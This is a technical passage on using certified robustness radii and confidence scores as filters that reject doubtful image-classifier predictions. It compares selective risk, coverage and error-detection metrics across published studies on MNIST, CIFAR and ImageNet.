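An operator can also learn much more from a certificate than from its absence. In the forest of 25 deep trees that Ranzato and Zanella verified on MNIST, a certificate divides the odds of an error by about 15. The error rate is 3.8% overall and roughly 0.25% among certified predictions. A missing certificate multiplies the odds by only 1.6, because the filter also rejects most correct predictions, and only about 6% of the rejected predictions were errors.

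Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 25% and the same pass rates as the MNIST network. Out of 10,000 predictions, 7,275 correct ones and 625 wrong ones pass, so the selective risk is 7.9%. The filter rejects 225 correct predictions and 1,875 wrong ones, so 89% of its rejections are errors. Failing the test still multiplies the odds of an error by 25, but those odds now start at 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 71. With these pass rates, half of all rejections are errors when the classifier's error rate is about 3.8%.

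A real classifier with a 25% error rate would probably not have such good pass rates. The CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues tested was wrong 26% of the time, and the radii of its correct and wrong predictions were closer together than the MNIST network's.

### Choosing ε

Raising ε can only lower the two pass rates, because a prediction that is stable within some distance is also stable within every smaller one. The operator has to decide how many correct predictions to give up for each additional error she catches. The table applies the formulas to the rejection rates that Liu and colleagues measured on the first 100 images in each group. The last column gives the number of additional rejections per additional error caught, compared with the row above.

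| Required radius ε | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors among rejected inputs | Extra rejections per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1.38% | – | – |
| 0.002 | 99.8% | 1.19% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.006 | 99.3% | 0.71% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.008 | 97.1% | 0.48% | 32% | 9 |
| 0.010 | 96.0% | 0.36% | 26% | 9 |
| 0.012 | 90.9% | 0.17% | 13% | 27 |
| 0.014 | 85.8% | 0.05% | 9% | 46 |
| 0.016 | 75.0% | 0% | 6% | 263 |

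Up to 0.006, none of the 100 correct images failed, so every rejection in the estimate is an error. Going from 0.014 to 0.016 catches about four more errors in 10,000 images but also rejects about another 1,085 correct predictions.

If a reviewer examines each rejected prediction and always gets it right, the last column is enough to choose ε. If an undetected error costs ten times as much as a review, raising ε is worthwhile up to 0.010, because each step takes at most nine reviews to catch one more error. The step to 0.012 is not worthwhile because it takes 27. If an undetected error costs a hundred times as much, the best value in the table is 0.014.

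A system without a fallback needs a different calculation. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) count an unaltered input as a failure if the classifier misclassifies it or declines to answer. They call the failure rate on unaltered inputs the nominal error. For inputs altered by an attacker, they count only wrong answers, because declining to answer avoids the harm. They prove that enlarging the region where a two-class classifier declines to answer raises the nominal error and lowers the error on altered inputs, however the region is chosen.

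The nominal error is e + (1 − e)(1 − a). For the MNIST network it rises from 1.38% without a filter to 4.3% at ε = 0.010 and 25% at ε = 0.016. By this measure, no filter can help on ordinary inputs. The measure is reasonable if a refusal is as bad as a mistake, but in most systems with a human reviewer a refusal is less harmful.

### "Unknown" does not mean "wrong"

Every rejection in the MNIST example came from an incomplete verifier, so some of the rejected predictions may be stable, and even the unstable ones may be correct.

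Suppose a faster but less precise tool fails to certify a random fifth of the predictions that were certified before, whether correct or wrong. The pass rate falls from 97% to 77.6% for correct predictions (a) and from 25% to 20% for wrong ones (b). The ratio b/a is unchanged, so the selective risk is still 0.36%. But coverage drops from 96% to 77%, and the share of errors among rejected predictions drops from 26% to 5%. Failing the test now multiplies the odds of an error by only 3.6. If the verifier runs out of time on every image, it rejects every prediction, including the 98.62% that are correct.

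The tool may not lose certificates at random. If it loses a larger share of the certificates for correct predictions than of those for wrong ones, the selective risk rises too. The operator should therefore measure a and b with the verifier, time limit and hardware that she will use, since each of these can affect which predictions pass.

She can also run an attack on the rejected predictions to separate those that are certainly unstable from those whose stability is unresolved. The two groups may have different error rates, which she can measure on labelled data.

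### Selective classification

A classifier that may decline to answer is called a selective classifier. The idea dates from the 1950s, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern networks. The paper pairs a classifier f with a selection function g, which is 1 for the inputs the classifier should answer and 0 for the rest. A certification filter is a selective classifier whose g(x) is 1 if the prediction for x has a certificate at ε.

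Usually g compares a score with a threshold that the operator can adjust. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The certified radius can serve as the score, and the coverage and selective risk columns in the table above then give eight points on the curve.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose an operating point. The operator can limit the selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. With a risk limit of 0.5%, the best row in the table is ε = 0.008, which has 97.1% coverage. With a minimum coverage of 90%, the best row is ε = 0.012, which has a risk of 0.17%.

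*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best filter, given full knowledge of the data, would reject an input whenever its probability of being misclassified exceeded some limit. Nobody knows that probability for a real input, so every practical score is a substitute for it. The certified radius is a good substitute if errors become steadily rarer as the radius grows. It was a poor one in the example with two Cauchy distributions, where the most stable predictions were among the least reliable.

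### Summarising a score in one number

Researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare scores without choosing a threshold. Granese and colleagues draw this curve by plotting the share of errors that a filter rejects, 1 − b, against the share of correct predictions that it rejects, 1 − a. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the rejection rates from the MNIST network with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.97, both for the first 100 images in each group and for the random 100.

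Another common measure is the false rejection rate, the share of correct predictions that a filter rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the errors. For the MNIST network, this rate is about 12% in the first sample and 16% in the random one.

Two scores with similar AUROCs can have very different false rejection rates. Granese and colleagues tested softmax confidence, the probability that a network assigns to its predicted class. On a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 93.8%, and catching 95% of the errors meant rejecting 18.2% of the correct predictions. On an SVHN network, the AUROC was 92.3%, but catching the same share of errors meant rejecting 38.6% of the correct predictions.

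Neither the AUROC nor the false rejection rate depends on how common errors are, so the operator can't determine her selective risk, the error rate among the predictions she keeps, from either one. The CIFAR-10 network was 95% accurate. Catching 95% of its errors would remove 475 wrong predictions out of 10,000, along with about 1,730 correct ones, and leave an error rate of about 0.3%. If the network had been wrong 25% of the time and the score had separated correct from wrong predictions equally well, both measures would be the same, but the remaining error rate would be about 2%.

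The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) does account for the error rate. It is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high scores.

Suppose a classifier makes one error in 100 predictions. If the error has the highest score, the selective risk is 100% when the filter accepts one prediction, 50% when it accepts two, 33% when it accepts three, and so on. The average over all 100 levels of coverage, the AURC, is 0.052. If the error is in 50th place, the AURC is 0.007. Moving the error from first place to second improves the AURC fifty times as much as moving it from 50th to 51st, although each change swaps only one pair of predictions.

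Traub and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another that had both higher accuracy and a higher AUROC. A few errors with very high scores caused this, and many of those images were ambiguous or mislabelled. An evaluation of certified radii could have the same problem, since a single mislabelled image with a very large radius would count heavily.

Their alternative, the AUGRC, averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. At a single threshold this share is eb, with no division by coverage. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it equals

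AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × A × (1 − A) + (1 − A)²/2,

where A is the classifier's accuracy. For the MNIST network, with A = 0.9862 and an AUROC of 0.974, the result is about 0.045%. A random score would give 0.69%. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

These averages are useful for comparing methods. An operator who has already chosen ε needs the coverage and selective risk at that value.

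### How certain the measured rates are

The calculation for 10,000 images used pass rates measured on only 100 correct and 100 wrong predictions. Three of the correct predictions failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 8.5% for the true failure rate. The interval for b is 17% to 35%. Both intervals are calculated as if the images were random draws, although the first 100 in a test set are not strictly random.

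The selective risk is 0.24% at the most favourable ends of both intervals and 0.53% at the least favourable ends, so the filter reduces the error rate considerably in either case. The share of rejections that are errors is far less certain, and could be anywhere from 10% to 65%, because it depends on the small number of correct predictions that fail. A few more or fewer such failures in the sample change the estimate severalfold. For the same reason, the factor of 25 by which a failure multiplies the odds could be as low as 8 or higher than 100.

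The perfect scores in the table are also uncertain. At ε = 0.006, no correctly classified image failed certification, but the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. If it were, only about 19% of the rejected images would be misclassified, not 100%. At ε = 0.016, if b were 3% instead of zero, the selective risk would be about 0.05%.

### What fresh labelled data can guarantee

The operator can also bound the selective risk directly, without estimating a and b. She fixes ε, runs the filter on labelled inputs that played no part in training the classifier or choosing ε, and counts the errors among those it accepts. If k of n accepted inputs are wrong, the upper limit B on the true selective risk is the solution of

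Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) Bʲ (1 − B)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk is B. With δ = 0.05, a true risk above B would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv take the formula from earlier work and note that it gives the tightest possible bound in this setting.

If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − B)ⁿ = 0.05, so B is about 3/n. After 300 accepted inputs without an error, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below 1%, or below 0.1% after 3,000. For 99.9% confidence, B is about 6.9/n.

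She should expect some errors if the true risk is close to the figure she wants to prove. To show that the MNIST filter's risk is below 0.36%, she would need about 830 accepted images without an error. If the true risk is exactly 0.36%, a sample of that size contains three errors on average, and she has a 5% chance of finding none. If she labelled 10,000 fresh images and found 35 errors among the 9,600 that the filter accepted, the upper limit on the risk would be 0.48%.

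The bound is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance. Trying several and keeping the one that looks best makes it more likely that the chosen threshold was merely lucky. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds corrects for this. With eight thresholds ε and an overall δ of 0.05, each gets 0.00625, and the bound after n accepted inputs without an error rises from 3/n to about 5.1/n.

Geifman and El-Yaniv build this correction into an algorithm that finds the threshold. It sorts m labelled inputs by score and runs a binary search for the lowest threshold whose bound is below the target risk. The search takes about log₂ m steps, so 5,000 inputs need 13, and each step uses δ/13. The guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score will give low coverage or fail to reach the target.

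They tested the algorithm with softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 network of 93.5% accuracy, using half of the held-out images to find the threshold and the other half to check it. With a target risk of 1% and δ = 0.001, the selected threshold accepted 78.6% of the check images, and 0.92% of those were wrong. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 accepted 48.8% of the images with a 5% target and 25.9% with a 2% target. The error rate on the check images stayed below the computed bound in every case they report. An operator could run the same algorithm on certified radii, although each radius takes several verifier calls.

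Unlike a stability certificate, the bound on selective risk is about correctness, but it holds only on average. The error rate can be much higher for some classes or kinds of image, as long as it is low enough for others to keep the average within the bound. The bound also requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, which would no longer be true after a change of camera or under deliberate attack.

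### Whether a threshold survives retraining

The operator may also need a new ε whenever she retrains the network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* gives an idea of how much the coverage can change. In it, Minh Le and Phuong Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

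The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images with certificates at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. Le and Cao report a gap of 83 points between the most and least certifiable networks. Their definition of robustness does not use the true label, so this share is the coverage of a certification filter. At the same ε, one network would answer most inputs and another would send most to the reviewer.

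The radii may vary much less than these figures suggest. The average share of certified images fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 percentage points for each 0.001, so a shift of about 0.001 in a network's typical radius would move its coverage by a standard deviation. Liu and colleagues trained three convolutional networks of the same design, and the mean radii of their correct predictions were 0.0174, 0.0175 and 0.0188, a range of similar size. Retraining is therefore riskiest when coverage falls steeply around the chosen threshold. The threshold of 0.010 in the earlier example is safer, because only a few correct predictions had radii below it.

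Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' certified shares on each. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966, so a network with high coverage on one half almost always had high coverage on the other. The differences between these networks are therefore not an accident of the images chosen, and a small sample is enough to detect them. After retraining, the operator can run the verifier on a few hundred recent inputs, which don't need labels, and adjust ε until coverage returns to its previous level.

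They repeated the experiment with images of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost. Accuracy was about 84%, and the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. The correlation between the two halves fell as low as 0.311. At that value of ε, the standard deviation was 5.9 points, only a little more than chance alone could produce with 100 images, so these networks may have differed less from one another.

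Restoring the old coverage doesn't guarantee the old selective risk. Le and Cao do not separate correct predictions from wrong ones, and with networks as accurate as theirs, 100 MNIST images would contain about one error at most. The pass rate of the errors, b, might therefore change in a retrained network without visibly affecting coverage. To measure b again, the operator needs labelled errors, which become scarcer as the classifier improves. At the average accuracy of the ten MNIST networks, a test set of 10,000 images contains about 53 errors. Even if none of them passed the filter, b could be as high as 5.5%.

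## Certified radius compared with confidence scores

A classifier already provides scores that an operator can use to reject doubtful predictions without extra computation, such as softmax confidence and the logit margin. For catching ordinary errors, a certificate is worth computing only if it separates correct predictions from wrong ones better than these scores do. Two of the most practical kinds of certificate can't, because they rank predictions in the same order as a score the operator already has.

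### Lipschitz certificates and the logit margin

If a single bound K limits how fast the margin can change for all inputs and all pairs of classes, the certified radius is the margin divided by K. Certifying at ε then means checking that the margin exceeds Kε. With K = √2 and ε = 0.5, the filter accepts every prediction with a margin above 0.71 and rejects the rest. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the certified radius has the same AUROC, false rejection rate and risk–coverage curve as the margin. An operator who chose a margin threshold of 0.71 from labelled data would get the same filter without knowing K.

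K is still needed for the proof, and it gives the threshold a meaning that doesn't depend on the scale of a network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the margins ten times as large. K grows by the same factor, so the radii stay the same. Radii, unlike margins, can therefore be compared between networks.

The margin also ranks predictions slightly differently from softmax confidence when there are more than two classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 have a margin of 1 and a softmax confidence of 58%. Scores of 2, 1.1 and −5 have a smaller margin, 0.9, but a higher confidence, 71%, because the third class gets almost no probability. The difference seems to matter little in practice. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.876 for softmax confidence and 0.874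 for the margin, from tests of four convolutional networks on each of four datasets.

### A reject output built into the network

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, make the certification filter part of the classifier. They add one output to the network, written ⊥, that stands for "reject". Let y_i be the score of class i, j the predicted class, and K_i a bound on how fast the score of class i can change. The new output is

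y_⊥ = max_{i≠j} (y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε).

The score y_⊥ is the highest level a rival class could reach relative to the predicted class if, within ε, the rival's score rose as fast as possible and the predicted class's score fell as fast as possible. If y_⊥ is below the predicted class's score, y_j, no rival can overtake the predicted class within ε, so the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network outputs ⊥.

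Because each class has its own bound, the required margin depends on the competing class. Suppose K is 1 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 3 for "lynx", and ε = 0.4. An image with scores of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for lynx gets y_⊥ = 4.8, so the network outputs "cat". A second image, with scores of 5 for cat, 0 for dog and 3.8 for lynx, gets y_⊥ = 5.4, so the network outputs ⊥, even though the margin is 1.2, compared with 1 for the first image.

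*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a tighter variant that bounds the difference between each pair of scores directly, for networks without bias terms. Let h be the output of the last hidden layer and w_i the weights that turn h into the score of class i. The bound for classes i and j is ‖w_j − w_i‖ times a constant that is the same for every pair. The difference between the two scores is (w_j − w_i)·h, and dividing it by ‖w_j − w_i‖ gives the distance from h to the flat boundary between the two classes, as in the linear case. This filter therefore ranks inputs by their distance to the decision boundary in the space of h.

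Ranking predictions by certified radius can give a different order from ranking them by margin, but it adds no information about the input when the radius is computed only from the output scores and precomputed bounds. The best possible rule based on the scores would therefore detect errors at least as well. A certificate can add information only if its bound depends on the particular input.

One way to get such a bound is to limit how fast the scores change within ε of the input, instead of everywhere. For their own CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues put the global constant between 11.0 and 15.8. Their lower bounds on the local constants averaged 3.7, which suggests that many inputs could have larger certified radii than the global bound gives them. However, they prove that for any finite set of inputs certified with local bounds, another classifier makes the same predictions on them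 and certifies them all with one global bound. In the two-class case, they construct a classifier whose score grows in proportion to the distance from its boundary, so its margin and its robustness radius rank inputs identically. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a classifier.

A certificate can also do worse than the margin if the software has a fault. Tobler and colleagues found that the published code for the reject output certified any prediction whose scores were all equal, at every ε. Such an input has a margin of zero, so any margin threshold would have rejected it. In another test, they rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network in a way that barely affected its behaviour but caused the code to produce false certificates. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 distance of 1.58, but attacks changed 8,682 of the certified predictions. To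 rule out such faults, Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

### Vote shares in randomized smoothing

The simpler smoothing formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), sets pB to 1 − pA, so the radius depends only on the vote share of the top class. Certifying at ε then means checking that this share exceeds Φ(ε/σ). With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 84.1%. Using a lower confidence limit for pA doesn't change the order of the predictions if the operator draws the same number of noisy copies for every input.

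The full formula can rank predictions differently from the top class's vote share because it also uses the runner-up's share. With σ = 0.5, a prediction with shares of 70% and 30% has a radius of 0.26, while one with shares of 65% and 5% has a radius of 0.51.

The vote share may still be a better score than the base network's softmax confidence, since it comes from many copies of the image instead of one. But the operator can use the share without computing a certificate, which takes far more copies. A share estimated from 100 copies has a standard error of at most five percentage points.

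### Certificates for the confidence value itself

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that counting votes discards how confident the network was in each one. If 95% of the noisy copies vote for the same class, the certified radius is 1.64σ whether the network was 99% confident in each vote or only 51%. They therefore average the softmax confidence over the copies and certify that average. If the average at x is e, then at any input within distance R it is at least

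Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − R/σ).

With e = 0.90, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the average confidence stays above 0.78. For a fixed R, this lower bound rises with e, so filtering by the bound is equivalent to setting a threshold on the average confidence e.

Kumar and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by also using the spread of the confidence values. Suppose half of the copies have a confidence of 0.6 and half have 0.9, for an average of 0.75. The simple bound allows for a confidence of 1 on three quarters of the copies and 0 on the rest, so with the same σ and R it guarantees only 0.57. But every copy has a confidence of at least 0.6, so only the additional 0.3 is at risk. The refined bound is 0.6 + 0.3 × Φ(−0.5), or 0.69, ignoring sampling error. Two images with the same average can therefore get different guarantees, so this certificate can rank inputs differently from the average alone.

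The guaranteed confidence is still the network's own estimate, so it doesn't prove that the class is correct, but it does limit what an attacker could have done. If the average confidence is at least 0.69 everywhere within R of the image received, and the attacker changed the original image by no more than R, then the average confidence for the original was also at least 0.69.

Kalita and Singh compared the two methods using flipped and slightly shifted copies instead of noisy ones, and averaging confidence also detected errors better than counting votes. Across 13 networks on CIFAR-10, the average confidence had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.742 for the share of agreeing votes. Part of this gap probably comes from tied scores, because when there are only a few copies, they often all agree. The average was no better than the softmax confidence of the unaltered image for these networks,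 but for 14 others it raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939.

### Estimating a radius for each input

In *RAT*, Yan and Weng test whether a radius computed separately for each input detects errors better than softmax confidence does. Their radii are estimates, not certificates, because the attack used to compute them can miss a nearer decision boundary. The attack uses the FGSM direction, which changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down depending on which makes the predicted class less likely. Neither of their two estimators needs the true label.

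The first estimator, RR-BS, doubles the size of the change to the image until the predicted class switches, then uses binary search to find the size at which it switches. Apart from rounding, the result can only overestimate the true radius, whereas a certified radius can only underestimate it. RR-BS takes one gradient calculation and 25 runs of the network per image.

RR-Fast replaces the search with a straight-line forecast. It moves the image by 0.01 in the same direction, measures how much of the predicted class's lead over each rival disappears, and calculates which rival would catch up first:

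estimated radius = min over rivals of (current lead / rate at which the lead shrinks).

If a margin of 2.0 falls to 1.5 after the input moves by 0.01, it is shrinking by 50 per unit of distance, so the estimated radius is 2.0/50 = 0.04. A Lipschitz certificate also divides a margin by a rate of change, but its rate is a proven bound for all inputs, while this one is measured at a single input. Two predictions with the same margin can therefore have different estimated radii, and an estimate can be too large or too small. Each estimate takes one gradient calculation and two runs of the network.

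### Training a network to keep its errors near the boundary

Yan and Weng also designed Radius Aware Training (RAT), which aims to increase the radii of correct predictions and reduce those of wrong ones. Standard adversarial training moves each training input, within ε, in the direction that most increases the loss, a measure of how badly the network's scores fit the true label, and then trains the network on the altered input. RAT moves inputs that the network currently classifies correctly in the same way, but moves misclassified inputs in the opposite direction, towards a correct answer. It trains on both the altered and unaltered versions of each input.

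In the one-number classifier, for example, the learned boundary is at 0.6946, but inputs above 0.5 belong to class 1. With ε = 0.1, RAT would move the correctly classified input 0.30 to 0.40, closer to the boundary, and train the network to keep returning class 0 there. It would move the misclassified input 0.60 to 0.70, where the network is already right, so training would have little to correct. An input deeper in the error region, such as 0.55, would move only to 0.65, where the network is still wrong, so training would push the boundary towards it. RAT therefore does little to correct errors near the boundary but trains the network to correct those further away. For the actual networks, Yan and Weng set ε to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level.

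### How well the estimated radius detects errors

The table compares the RR-BS radius with softmax confidence on the same RAT-trained networks. The false rejection rates are measured when each method catches 95% of the errors.

| Data and network | Accuracy | AUROC, radius | AUROC, softmax | False rejections, radius | False rejections, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 97.6% | 0.959 | 0.937 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
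| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 95.7% | 0.948 | 0.941 | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 82.1% | 0.893 | 0.894 | 34.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 76.4% | 0.864 | 0.869 | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.3% | 0.847 | 0.868 | 53.1% | 47.4% |

The radius is clearly ahead only in the first row, and even that result is uncertain. The softmax figure of 33.8% has a standard deviation of 19.6 points over three runs, compared with 2.4 points for the radius. Yan and Weng had 8,000 test images left after setting aside a fifth for tuning, and the network misclassified about 190 of them. Catching 95% of these errors allows only about ten misses, so a few very confident errors can change the false rejection rate a lot. The AUROC difference of 0.021 is more dependable, because AUROC uses all of the errors and the difference is about twice the standard deviation of the softmax AUROC.

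On CIFAR-100 the two scores are about equal, and on ImageNet the radius is worse by both measures. This contradicts Yan and Weng's claim that their method outperforms confidence scores on every dataset and network. Softmax confidence on an ordinary ResNet-50 also outperformed the radius on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.864 and a false rejection rate of 46.0%. On the RAT-trained network, softmax confidence had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.868 but also a higher false rejection rate of 47.4%. Any benefit on ImageNet therefore came from the training, which also improved accuracy by about one point, and not from the radius.

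The radius may be most useful for errors that the network makes with high confidence. When Yan and Weng kept only predictions above a given softmax confidence, every score became worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, but the radius worsened least. They also report that the radius beat the other scores on CIFAR-10 images with each of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

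### Whether robust training separates errors from correct predictions

Training for robustness makes radii larger, but it improves a filter only if the radii of correct predictions grow relative to those of wrong ones. Yan and Weng report two conflicting sets of results on this. The radii below are medians in units of 10⁻⁴, and "reversed" training moves every training input towards a correct answer.

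| Training | ResNet-18: radius, correct | ResNet-18: radius, wrong | ResNet-18: AUROC | WideResNet-28: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 | 0.926 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 | 0.955 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 | 0.950 |
| RAT | – | – | – | 0.959 |

On the ResNet-18, adversarial training multiplied the median radius of correct predictions by 3.7 and that of wrong ones by 2.9, while the AUROC barely changed. Yan and Weng conclude that adversarial training affects both groups alike and so can't separate them. On the WideResNet-28, however, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955, almost as much as RAT did. The two methods differ by 0.004, which is less than the standard deviation of the adversarial training result, 0.007.

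The conflict may come from the network or from a difference in dataset, since the caption of the ResNet-18 table doesn't name one. The table also gives no standard deviations. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, is a third possibility. Yan and Weng used it in RAT training. If they also used it for the adversarial and reversed versions but not for the ordinary network, it could explain why all three improved. On this architecture, Mixup alone had an AUROC of 0.934 with softmax confidence as the score, compared with 0.898 for ordinary training.

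Larger radii probably did not cause the improvement, because the reversed training shrank the radii on the ResNet-18 yet helped nearly as much as adversarial training on the WideResNet-28. Altered training inputs may instead make the network's scores change more smoothly, so that a simple attack estimates the radius more accurately. Measuring the radii of both groups with a stronger attack or a verifier, before and after training, would test this explanation.

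Tobler and colleagues report results with actual certificates for three networks they trained with the method of Leino and colleagues. They give coverage, accuracy and certified accuracy at a fixed L2 distance, which is enough to calculate both pass rates and the selective risk.

| Data | ε | Accuracy | Coverage | Correct inputs certified (a) | Wrong inputs certified (b) | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
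| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 97% | 21% | 0.36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.7% | 89% | 38% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.1% | 62% | 24% | 22% |

The MNIST pass rates are close to the 97% and 25% that Liu and colleagues found for an ordinary network at an L-infinity distance of 0.010, but the L2 guarantee is stronger. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by up to 0.0107 gives an L2 distance of at most 0.3. The L2 guarantee covers all such changes, as well as much larger changes to a few pixels. Robust training made the filter usable at a stricter standard of stability, with only a slight difference in how well it separated errors from correct predictions.

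Leino and colleagues' training objectives may help explain why many errors still pass certification. Their basic objective treats ⊥ as a wrong answer for every training input, so it rewards certificates only for correct predictions. A second objective, which they found gave higher certified accuracy, adds a term that penalises ⊥ even when the predicted class is wrong. This term can make errors more stable too, as could the stability score in Ranzato and Zanella's genetic training.

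### Independent comparisons from 2025 and 2026

According to Kalita and Singh, stability can improve on confidence scores only if errors tend to respond to perturbations differently from correct predictions with the same scores. If a correctly classified image and a misclassified one have identical scores that tend to respond in the same way, testing that response doesn't help tell them apart.

They checked this with six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, a little noise and JPEG compression. Their stability score combines the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same with how steady the confidence stays. Its AUROC was only 0.819, compared with an average of 0.876 for softmax on the same networks. Among images with similar margins, how much the scores moved was almost useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.515. The test used ordinary changes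 rather than the worst case within ε, so it remains unclear what a robustness radius could add.

They also propose a certificate that is a margin threshold by design. The operator applies the six changes to a sample of unlabelled images, measures how far the scores move, and sets the threshold high enough to cover 95% of the sample. A new image from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of passing and still changing class under any of the six changes. On average across datasets of very different difficulty, certified predictions were correct 98.9% of the time and the others 82.6%, but only 23.2% of the images passed. The share that passed ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes.

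Other recent work also finds softmax confidence hard to beat. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 benchmark in which softmax confidence was the best score across many datasets and architectures. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), softmax confidence and entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes, ranked a ten-class network's errors almost identically. A score based on distances between image features did worse, and combining it with the other two weakened error detection.

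Confidence scores are hard to beat, but they can still miss many errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) tested them on software samples collected month by month. On one dataset, no score ranked more than a third of a month's errors, on average, among that month's 400 most uncertain samples. Comparing certified radii with these scores on the same networks would show whether the radii catch any of the errors that the scores miss.

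### Cost against benefit

The time needed to compute a certificate depends mostly on whether the bound is specific to the input. Leino and colleagues timed four methods on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their global Lipschitz bound took 0.4 seconds, a method with local bounds took 5.8 seconds, a later version of Wong and Kolter's method took 42 minutes, and randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. Of these certificates, the global Lipschitz bound also ranks predictions most like the margin.

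Estimating a radius takes much less computation than most input-specific certificates. On the WideResNet-28, Yan and Weng processed 952 images per second with softmax confidence, 825 with RR-Fast, 60 with RR-BS and 9 with a version of RR-BS that uses a stronger attack. The AUROC was 0.957 for RR-Fast and 0.965 for the slowest version. If the radius helps on a particular network, a rough estimate provides most of the benefit.

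Lipschitz networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues trained an ordinary network that was 85.7% accurate and a certifiable one that was 77.0% accurate. The certifiable network both classified correctly and certified 58.4% of the images. On 10,000 images, it would make 2,300 errors, compared with 1,430 for the ordinary network. Its filter would have to reject 38% of its errors to let through no more than the ordinary network makes without a filter. The filter would also reject about a quarter of its correct predictions.

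An operator concerned only with ordinary errors can therefore start with softmax confidence or the margin on the most accurate network available, and test an estimated radius as a second score. The case for certificates is stronger when someone may have altered the inputs. When Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, softmax confidence was usually higher for the attacked images than for the originals, and its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.37, worse than guessing. Their stability score reached an AUROC of 0.83. But on four of the networks, an attacker who knew about that score and could change each pixel by up to 4/255 could lower its AUROC to 0.09, though only 6% of those attacks still changed the predicted class. Knowing about a certification filter doesn't help an attacker in this way, because its guarantee holds against every attack within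 ε.

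## Misclassified inputs that are certified

Certification filters can let through a sizeable share of a classifier's errors. Tobler and colleagues, for example, issued certificates for between 21% and 38% of their three networks' errors. An error passes an exact filter if the classifier assigns the same wrong class to every point within ε. Bad training data, an unfamiliar input, training for too much stability, or a determined attacker can cause this. Other errors pass because the certifier is faulty. The operator can address each cause, but a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

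### Systematic errors

A network makes systematic errors when it has learned a wrong rule for a whole group of inputs. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) imagine a network that labels a photograph of a cat "dog" because the picture contains a tennis ball. Tennis balls may have appeared mostly with dogs in the training data, so the network treats the ball as evidence of a dog.

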